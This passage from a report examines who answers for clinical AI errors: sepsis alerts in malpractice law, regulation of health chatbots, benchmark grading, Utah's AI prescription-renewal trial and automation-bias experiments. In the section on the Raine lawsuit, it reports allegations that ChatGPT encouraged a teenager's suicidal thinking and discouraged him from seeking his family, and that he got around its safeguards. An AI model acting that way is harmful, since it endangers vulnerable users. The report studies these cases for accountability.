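Her expert would cite the treatment guidelines, which call for a rapid investigation when sepsis is possible. The doctor's expert would answer that most such alerts are wrong. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 at its best-balanced threshold flagged about nine patients for each one with sepsis. Much then depends on what the doctor did with the alert, although the man died either way. If the notes show that the doctor examined him, found him lucid with a clean wound, and asked for another check in an hour, the decision may have been reasonable even though it was wrong. If the software's log shows that the doctor closed the alert after four seconds and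 never saw him, the decision looks much worse.

The widow also has to prove causation, which may be harder. Suppose 10% of patients like him die if treated promptly and 15% if treated six hours late. The share of deaths after late treatment that the delay caused is

(15% − 10%) / 15% = 1/3

so the delay probably did not cause his death. On these averages alone, it would have had to more than double the risk before she could win. Her expert could argue that he was stronger than the average patient, and some states compensate people for a lost chance of survival, but otherwise she loses.

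Evidence that an alert saves lives may not help plaintiffs much either. Prompt confirmation of TREWS alerts was associated with an 18.7% reduction in deaths. Even if speed caused all of that reduction, a prompt response would have saved fewer than one in five of the patients who died after a slow one. If the families of a hundred such patients sued, all could lose because none could prove that a prompt response would probably have saved their relative, even though about 19 of the patients would have lived.

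Now suppose the alert was false and the man has a blood clot in his lung. The doctor trusts the alert, gives antibiotics and a large volume of fluid, and does not look for another cause until the afternoon. The widow's expert would say that a competent doctor would have considered a clot so soon after a hip operation. The doctor could reply that the hospital's protocol and the government's quality measure both called for treatment. That reply has some force, but a doctor must still judge whether the alert is right. The hospital might also be at fault if its protocol required doctors to follow the alert.

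A lawsuit over a missed case of sepsis is easier to bring than one over a false alarm. The missed case can end in death, with a clear timeline and a logged warning as evidence. A false alarm more often leads to a few needless doses of antibiotics, or occasionally a gut infection, and few lawyers would take a case worth so little. Many small harms can together outweigh one large one, but courts mostly hear cases about the large one. A doctor who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to treat.

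### The cases so far

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside medicine. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court let stand a claim that a confusing screen in drug-management software had led physicians to believe wrongly that they had scheduled a medication. A safety engineer would call this a use error. Plaintiffs often failed when they could not explain to judges how and why the software had gone wrong. A patient would find this especially hard to explain if the software used an ensemble of decision trees. Judges also did not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about an infusion pump could affect a later case about a sepsis model.

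The closest precedent for a missed alert is the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Heart-screening software classified Joshua Sampson, a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects, as "normal", and he died weeks later. The court allowed the claim against his physicians to go to trial, which alleged that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves. It rejected the negligence claim against the developer, partly because the software licence, to which Sampson was not a party, left final decisions to the physicians.

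Clinicians who claim the final say also take on responsibility for the decision. In its 2026 white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a surgeons' society accepts that surgeons are responsible for the decisions they make while delivering care, then asks who else should be responsible if AI advice was flawed. In Japan, a 2018 health ministry notification treats AI as a tool and leaves final responsibility for diagnosis with the physician, according to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*.

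Courts had not settled much more by 2026. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on duty, causation or how to divide liability when patients sue over AI tools, and no clear framework for claims against developers. Two Alabama rulings from early that year, neither about AI, suggest how a suit over an ignored alert might go. Maynard Nexsen's *Alabama Supreme Court Appellate Alert* (2026) reports that in *Armour v. Southeast Alabama Medical Center*, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled against a patient for lack of evidence on causation, although an expert had testified that calling a vascular surgeon would have prevented the harm. Six weeks earlier, in *Keister v. Neurology Consultants*, it had revived a claim about a delayed diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, although the expert did not "know specifically" whether the delay had made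 the outcome worse, according to Maynard Nexsen.

Government lawyers can act against a company even if no patient has been injured. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' care and drafts clinical notes. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe" one below 1 in 100,000 (the same rate). The attorney general called these figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they might violate the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures, and the settlement did not establish who was right.

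According to the news site Healthcare Dive, Pieces looked for severe errors by sampling summaries at random, using a second AI system to flag suspicious ones, and having a physician review those. The physician would not see any error that the second system missed. To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, a company would also have to check about 300,000 sampled summaries and find no severe errors.

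The settlement imposed no fine. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, if Pieces uses accuracy figures in its marketing, it must either explain them and how it calculates them or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses. The order lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to end it after one. The terms are modest, but they require roughly what the Michigan researchers wanted from Epic, and Texas obtained them without having to prove that anyone had been hurt.

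### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Because there are so few verdicts, researchers have run experiments. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave American adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

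Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added German adults and German physicians, the profession that supplies Germany's court experts. The average ratings were:

| Dose given | Dose the AI advised | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
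| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Larger | Larger | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard | Larger | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Larger | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, Americans rated the physician 1.2 points higher if the AI had agreed with the dose, whichever dose it was. In 2023 the difference was 0.4. Tacconelli and colleagues call their result a replication, and the order of the four ratings is the same, but the effect was about two-thirds smaller. People may have grown more used to AI that makes mistakes, or the two samples may have differed. Nearly all the averages are above the midpoint of 4, so most groups leaned towards thinking that even a physician who departed from both the AI and standard care could have been reasonable.

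A sepsis alert normally points towards standard treatment, so the doctor who ignored a correct alert resembles the physician in the bottom row, and the doctor who followed a false one resembles the one in the top row. If jurors reacted to sepsis as these participants did to chemotherapy, the law would again favour treating.

Radiologists face a similar pressure. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When the case involved a missed brain bleed and did not mention AI, just over 56% sided with the patient. This fell to 50% if an AI system had missed the bleed too, and rose to nearly 75% if the AI had found it. When both had missed the bleed and participants were told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong, only a third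 sided with the patient.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up published in March 2026, tested whether radiologists could protect themselves by reading a scan before seeing the AI's result. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged a bleed that the radiologist still did not see. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. That fell to 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand. This is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment's version without AI, so an independent first reading seems to have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. However, it also doubles the reading, and a ward doctor who gets several alerts an hour may not have time for an equivalent step.

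None of these people heard expert witnesses or argued with other jurors, and each read only one short scenario, so the results are a better guide to what a lawyer should emphasise than to how a trial would end. The best defence for a doctor who dismissed a sepsis alert could be to show the jury how often such alerts are false, using the low PPV that nurses complain about.

### Contracts and cautious advice

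Much of lawyers' influence over hospital software comes when they negotiate its purchase, long before any trial. *Sampson* gives developers a reason to put final responsibility on the clinician in every licence, and Hogan Lovells suggests repeating the message in marketing and training. But salespeople have reasons to encourage reliance on the software. Pieces told hospitals that its product drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", and the Texas agreement describes its products as "meant to be relied on by physicians", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). A company that both promotes reliance and disclaims responsibility wants staff to trust its software but to take the blame when something goes wrong.

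Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals negotiate contracts under which the developer pays for errors in the model's output and the hospital pays for poor deployment or misuse. The contracts would also require developers to disclose how they validated a model and how to audit it. Mello and Guha think hospitals can get these terms because many AI developers are competing for their business. That may be true when the developer is a start-up, but a hospital that already keeps all its records in Epic's software has less room to bargain with Epic. The two sides could also disagree about who should pay under the proposed split, for example if a nurse misses a correct alert because it appeared on a crowded screen.

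Contracts and settlements can also limit what people find out about faults. Some vendors of health-record software once used contracts to restrict what customers could say publicly. Rules under the 21st Century Cures Act now stop developers of certified health-record software from banning discussion of matters such as usability, security and users' experiences, but they don't require vendors to publish their own test results. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record, so a hospital may never learn that another one paid a family over the same alert.

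Legal advice can influence care even if nobody sues. In an interview for Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, Mello said lawyers were strongly warning clients about the risks of AI, which could stop hospitals from "doing things that could really help patients". Doctors also adjust to legal risk. Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed 10 physicians for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*. The physicians still saw their own clinical judgement as the best protection for patients and themselves, but they worried that they would defer to an AI system when rushed, and were unsure how to document its use. The sample is too small to show how common these views are.

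### Europe's new directive

A licence like HeartWise's will protect developers less in the European Union because, under the new Product Liability Directive, no contract can exclude a developer's liability to an injured person. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and a developer is liable for a defect even if it took every care. These rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

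It also changes what a patient has to prove. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. These rules would help claimants in the position of many of the American plaintiffs, who lost because they could not explain why the software had failed.

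The patient's claim still requires a defect, which means that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. It isn't obvious how much safety people are entitled to expect from a sepsis alert. At its best-balanced threshold, version 2 missed about 18 of every 100 cases at Mass General Brigham, so a single miss is consistent with its tested performance. A court might more readily find a defect in the failure to warn staff about this miss rate, or in a low score for a patient whose blood count is late, than in the miss itself.

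A hospital that retrains a model can also become liable as its manufacturer if the retraining substantially modifies the model outside the original manufacturer's control. If the developer advised the retraining, a European hospital could argue that the developer had kept control, but no court has tested that argument. The directive does not cover carelessness by doctors or hospitals, which remains subject to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but has withdrawn it.

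### Late verdicts and compelled evidence

Litigation is a poor way to find out quickly whether software is safe. A malpractice suit can take years, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Most injuries never lead to a suit, and NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* reassures clinicians that few negligent injuries become claims.

The results are also inconsistent. Mello and Guha found that some courts allowed negligence claims against software developers, while one, in a case outside medicine, dismissed design claims, reasoning that algorithms are not products and that liability might infringe free speech. Plaintiffs suing over chatbots are now testing product liability again. Jurors disagree too. In the Brown experiment, people who read the same facts about a missed bleed split almost evenly, so a hospital could win one case and lose an identical one without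 learning what to change.

Lawyers, unlike the other professions, can make people hand over evidence. The Michigan team could test Epic's model only because its hospital was a customer. A plaintiff's lawyer whose case survives the early stages can demand a vendor's internal tests, complaint files and emails, and question its engineers under oath. The public record doesn't show why Epic began rebuilding its sepsis model in February 2021, but a lawsuit might reveal the reason. Texas got Pieces to hand over its calculations and supporting evidence. Berz argues that English courts can draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controls.

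This power works only if somebody sues and the case lasts long enough. Judges often let companies keep trade secrets out of the public file, and a settlement can keep the rest private. The next hospital to buy a vendor's software may therefore never see the documents that led the vendor to pay one family.

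## Who decides when the public uses a health chatbot directly?

Suppose the man with the new hip is already at home when his fever starts. Late at night, his daughter tells a chatbot that he is hot and a little confused, and asks whether he can wait until morning. No nurse sees the answer before the daughter acts on it. The chatbot can't detect that he is breathing fast, and she may not think to mention it. If she leaves him in bed and he dies, the company may never learn of the death.

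All four professions lose something they relied on in the hospital. Clinicians can't examine the patient at the bedside or overrule the software the way Hart did in Nevada. Engineers could run a silent trial of a sepsis alert because it does one job and the hospital holds the patients' later records. The daughter's chatbot also writes cover letters and plans holidays, and nobody can link its answers to what happened next. Regulators start from the purpose a manufacturer declares, but makers of general-purpose chatbots often declare no medical purpose. Malpractice lawyers have no doctor or nurse whose conduct they can compare with a competent colleague's.

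ChatGPT also serves far more people than any hospital. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask it health and wellness questions. If one in 10,000 of them got a dangerously wrong answer, a rate invented here for illustration, that would be 23,000 people a week. A fair comparison would also count the people who would otherwise have had no advice at all.

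### A device by definition, a consumer product in practice

The Cures Act exemption covers only software that advises health professionals. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA says that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Read literally, this includes the chatbot that answers the daughter. Yet companies offer ChatGPT and its rivals to the public as consumer products, without FDA clearance.

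A product is legally a medical device only if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. When OpenAI launched a health feature in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But the FDA can infer a company's intention from its marketing as well as its disclaimers. In June, OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as helping people understand laboratory results and as better than before at recognising when someone may need urgent care. The FDA could cite that as evidence if it wanted to classify ChatGPT as a device.

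The FDA has shown little sign of wanting to regulate these chatbots. It says it will apply its existing policies to software for patients, and those policies leave many low-risk functions alone. One of them, revised on 6 January 2026, covers general wellness products, which are low-risk and encourage a healthy lifestyle. Gonzalez and Newberger explain that the definition stayed the same but that many more products now fit it. The FDA had earlier warned WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, that estimating blood pressure was inherently medical. Under the revised policy, a wearable may estimate blood pressure or blood glucose if it is non-invasive, makes no claims about disease, does not replace an authorised device and does not prompt specific medical action.

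Such a product may also tell users that seeing a professional could help, but not that a reading is abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this distinction to confuse people. The FDA wrote these conditions for sensors, but they show that the wellness category is a poor fit for a health chatbot. The most useful thing the chatbot could tell the daughter is that confusion with a fever after surgery is abnormal and that her father needs a hospital tonight. If a chatbot had to avoid medical claims as carefully as a wristband does, it would be least helpful when someone was seriously ill.

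The FDA has looked more closely at mental health. On 6 November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not authorised any such device. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, and variations such as selling it without a prescription. Much of the discussion concerned how the product would respond to a suicidal user and when a human should step in. The committee only gives advice. It was also considering a product whose maker admits that it is medical, so the meeting offered little guidance on people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot.

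### How HealthBench marks an answer

Without a regulator's test, the best-known evidence comes from the developers, who hire doctors to help produce it. OpenAI published one such test, HealthBench, in May 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese test, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by language models. A team of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion adds up to 10 points, or deducts up to 10 for something a reply should avoid.

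The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. A second model, GPT-4.1, then checks the reply against one criterion at a time and decides whether it meets it. The score for the conversation is

score = points earned, after deductions / all positive points available

and the model's overall score is the average across conversations. For the daughter's question, with invented criteria, two replies might score as follows:

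| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get emergency care now | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that infection after surgery can cause fever and confusion | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Asks about his breathing and alertness | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests leftover antibiotics | −8 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 10/21 (48%) | 11/21 (52%) |

The long reply scores higher, although only the short one tells him to go to hospital. Physicians could prevent this by adding a large deduction for replies that leave out emergency care, but they would have to foresee the problem in each conversation. *ClinConsensus* calls HealthBench's method compensatory, because points for meeting one criterion can make up for missing another. Its own scoring requires a reply to meet enough criteria at once.

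OpenAI's 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. In an OpenAI chart from that year, the company's o3 model scored 59.8% and the older GPT-4o scored 32.0%. On a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, o3 scored 31.6% and GPT-4o scored zero. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, noted that performance fell by a third when researchers looked at a model's worst replies, a drop that the averages hide. The Decoder reported that doctors could improve the replies of models from September 2024 by editing them, but that by April 2025 the newest models outscored doctors with unedited replies.

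All these scores depend on GPT-4.1 marking replies as a doctor would. To check this, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from physicians on 34 shared criteria. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. In a smaller comparison using 52 of the original English cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, found that automated graders agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with each other (about 0.67 against 0.73, where 1.0 is perfect agreement).

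Agreement between doctors is a low standard, though. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two doctors marking at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35% of cases. Disagreement was highest over whether a reply sought enough context (30.0%) and over emergency referrals (25.8%), the two things that matter most to the daughter.

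Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, so the disagreement did not come mainly from a few strict doctors. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Doctors might therefore agree somewhat more often if the conversations were more complete. But the daughter's message would also be incomplete, so a test without such messages would be easier to mark and less like real use.

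### When doctors write the criteria and the company owns the test

OpenAI's successor test, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' work instead of the public's questions. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced 15,079 conversations from real clinicians' chats to 525 tasks. According to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, about a third came from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The results in April 2026 were:

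| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Physicians do badly on these criteria even though physicians wrote them. The models may simply give better answers, but the criteria may also reward a thoroughness that doctors, who are used to examining patients and asking questions, do not put into writing. OpenAI has better evidence from a later experiment, in which a separate panel of physicians, rather than an automated grader, compared 3,500 written replies from doctors and several models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which anyone can use for free, above the doctors, and the model also missed fewer warning signs. On this evidence, the chatbot might well give the daughter a better answer than a doctor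 who wrote back knowing only what she had typed.

A good written answer does not guarantee a good decision. In a British experiment that Bean and colleagues published in 2026, nearly 1,300 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever methods they normally would. Users left out important details and did not always follow the right suggestion. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones ask better questions, so the gap may be smaller now. HealthBench can't measure this gap, because its conversations are already written and nobody has to act on the replies.

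OpenAI has had more than 260 physicians in 60 countries review over 700,000 replies. They have real influence, but OpenAI chooses the conversations, the grader and the score that is good enough for release. Nothing published suggests the physicians could stop the release of a model they thought was unsafe, so their position is advisory in Abbott's terms. It may resemble intellectual jurisdiction because they define a good answer and the software does the work.

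OpenAI can fairly reply that outsiders can check HealthBench, unlike the performance documents Epic gave its customers in 2021. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) retested GPT-4.1 as a grader and got an agreement score of 0.707, almost the same as OpenAI's 0.709. It then used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. This didn't require Google's permission because the criteria are public, but it meant judging Google's product with a competitor's criteria and grader.

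*MDIA* warns of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models also issues the test, and treats the scores as technical evidence rather than a substitute for clinical trials. Its creators also have a system to promote, but the warning is sound. Other tests can reduce the problem. When a model and its first grader come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* reports the model's rank under a second grader. The independent tester Artificial Analysis has its own health index, one edition of which ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 61, Claude Fable 5.1 second with 58 and GPT-6 Astra third with 52. OpenAI's model leads on OpenAI's test but not on this one. This doesn't prove bias, because the tests contain different tasks and the models are from different months, but it does show that "best at health" depends on who writes the tasks.

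### Who may call it therapy?

Psychologists have objected most strongly to chatbots that people use as therapists. The American Psychological Association asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to investigate chatbots that posed as therapists. In a health advisory in November 2025, it warned people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified professional, because these products lacked sufficient evidence and regulation. It did not reject the technology altogether, and it wants psychologists to help develop and test it. The association's position is boundary work, since it would protect psychologists' livelihoods and give them a new role, but it is also a reasonable response to chatbots falsely presented as licensed therapists.

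The American Psychiatric Association offers doctors and patients a set of questions for choosing a mental health app, covering privacy, clinical evidence and ease of use. These questions suit an app with one purpose and a stable design. They would be hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which can give sensible advice about insomnia but behave differently after an update.

Illinois gave the professions legal support in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative tasks but not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. Nevada also restricted AI in mental health care that year, and California prohibited AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence.

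The Illinois law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A start-up that advertises an AI therapist is therefore clearly at legal risk, but a company whose general-purpose chatbot people regularly use to discuss the same problems may not be. As with the FDA, a company can reduce its legal risk by claiming less, even if people use its product in the same way. The law could also remove purpose-built services, whose makers are more likely to have consulted therapists, and leave people with chatbots that were not designed for this use.

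A 2025 Utah law instead allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human and limits how companies use what people tell them. A company can gain some legal protection by adopting a written safety policy that involves licensed therapists in development. This gives psychologists a role in building the product, which Illinois law does not, though it does not give them a monopoly.

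### Lawsuits over deaths

Families can sue over a death whether or not a company declared a medical purpose, so courts can examine products that neither the FDA nor Illinois clearly covers. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let claims about the app's design proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

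The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but nobody intervened. If that is right, a safety engineer would recognise the failure, because it resembles a sepsis alert that no clinician receives.

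OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The terms may help OpenAI in court, but they are little evidence that the chatbot is safe. Medical device manufacturers have to plan for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a distressed teenager might keep rephrasing a question.

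OpenAI has also added parental controls and consulted more than 170 mental health clinicians. In October 2025, it reported that the clinicians' work had helped cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so this measure has the same weakness as HealthBench. The company has a stronger defence against the demand that someone always intervene. If people knew that a chatbot might report them to their family or the police, some would stop confiding in it, including some who had nobody else to tell.

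### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

In Utah, the dispute is about a task the law had reserved for clinicians. On 6 January 2026, the state made an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. A patient answers the system's questions, and it decides whether to renew the medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 common medicines, but not controlled substances or new prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend rules for a trial like this, but only if the agency regulating the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

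Physicians objected at once. Although Doctronic claimed that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that accuracy claims "do not replace clinical judgment" and that even a small error rate could cause real harm at scale. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. In a letter of 20 April, it argued that every renewal requires a new assessment of doses, side effects and interactions, and urged the state to suspend the programme immediately.

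The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In the second phase, a clinician would review prescriptions soon after the system issued them, and in the third, a clinician would review only a random sample. The board had medical expertise and a duty to protect the public, but it could not stop the trial. The officials reminded it that it "serves in an advisory capacity" and objected that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

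Results from the first five months appeared in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the percentages, which would work out as follows for 1,000 requests:

| System's decision | Requests | What Doctronic's physicians thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | First reviewer agreed with about 655 and wanted more information on 65 |
| Refer to a physician | 280 | Agreed with about 193 and found 87 overly cautious |

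A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of the 720. Neither accepted the remaining 22 or so. The 91% from the first review is the more cautious figure, because counting a renewal as correct if either physician approves can only raise the rate. That 91% is well below the 99.2% Doctronic advertised, perhaps because the advertised figure came from different cases. The sample was small and the reviewers worked with the company, though the state has begun an independent review.

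State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, in slides for the board, reports that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. OpenAI uses the same comparison to defend HealthBench's grader, but it is weaker evidence in Utah because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system never asked about a new symptom, the physicians would not know about it either, and both could agree on the wrong decision. Access to the patient's medical record would help, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require it. The state later listed better use of records among its improvements and removed one drug from the programme.

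The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems or wrongly refuses medicines before the system works without a physician's prior approval. This is fair, although doctors do not have to produce such evidence about their own renewals. Running out of medicine also harms people, and Doctronic argues that its system prevents this. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits.

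Responsibility for errors is also unsettled. Doctronic has a malpractice policy covering the AI. But Michelle Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not decided whether such a company is liable for mistakes as a prescribing doctor would be, mostly because no one had brought the question to them.

Since the April letters, the state has set up a joint working group with the board and asked it to help assess about 40 new proposals. Its wider advisory group includes Mello and Mark Sendak, who worked on Duke's Sepsis Watch. The board seems to have gained some influence. Nolla Health worked with it before starting a trial of first prescriptions for acne creams in the autumn, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the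 next 500, the software prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily.

Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a device that needs FDA review. The FDA's guidance suggests it is, since the software recommends treatment to patients and analyses photographs of their faces. But in July, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the renewals trial.

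Utah is also considering permanent arrangements. One idea in the State of Utah slides is to license AI systems somewhat as the state licenses physicians, with FDA evaluation in place of medical school, followed by a monitored "digital residency". The state could revoke a system's licence, but it could not discipline the engineers who built the system in the same way, because they are not licensed. The division of professional licensing would enforce the rules, and the medical board would presumably continue to advise the division.

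## Can each community rely on the others' checks?

Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals depends on physicians to catch the software's mistakes. Hospital software also depends on assumptions about who checks it. When the FDA exempts decision support, it assumes that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Clinicians tend to assume that somebody tested the software before it reached their ward, but vendors and researchers tell each hospital to test it on its own patients. If a patient is harmed, a court looks partly at what other hospitals customarily do.

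Each assumption is reasonable if the others hold. But suppose a 40-bed hospital switches on a sepsis alert without testing it. Its nurses trust the alert because the hospital bought it, and the hospital trusts it because hundreds of others use it. If most of those hospitals also skipped the test, this one can cite common practice as a defence in court, though a judge could reject that defence, as Learned Hand did in the tugboat case. The alert can therefore go unchecked even when everyone does much the same as their colleagues elsewhere.

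### Do clinicians catch the software's mistakes?

The FDA doubts that clinicians can properly review urgent advice, partly because of automation bias. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary from the law firm Cooley, objects that the agency supports this concern with a single article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. Experiments with clinicians now provide much better evidence.

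In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Seeing a standard model's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The biased models' predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

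About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a biased model's map could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density in an elderly patient. That should have exposed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, only slightly less than without the map, and the difference could be due to chance. This weakens the case for an exemption that rests on clinicians' review. However, a heat map doesn't show what the model inferred from the highlighted parts, so a plain sentence saying that the score was high because of the patient's age might have worked better.

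The averages also give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If a share b of a model's predictions were biased like this and the rest resembled the standard model's, clinicians without explanations would benefit overall only if

2.9 × (1 − b) > 11.3 × b

which requires b to be below about 20%.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians put the right diagnosis first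 in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. The errors affected only half of their cases, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but because the researchers planted the errors themselves, the result reflects the physicians' behaviour more than the model's quality.

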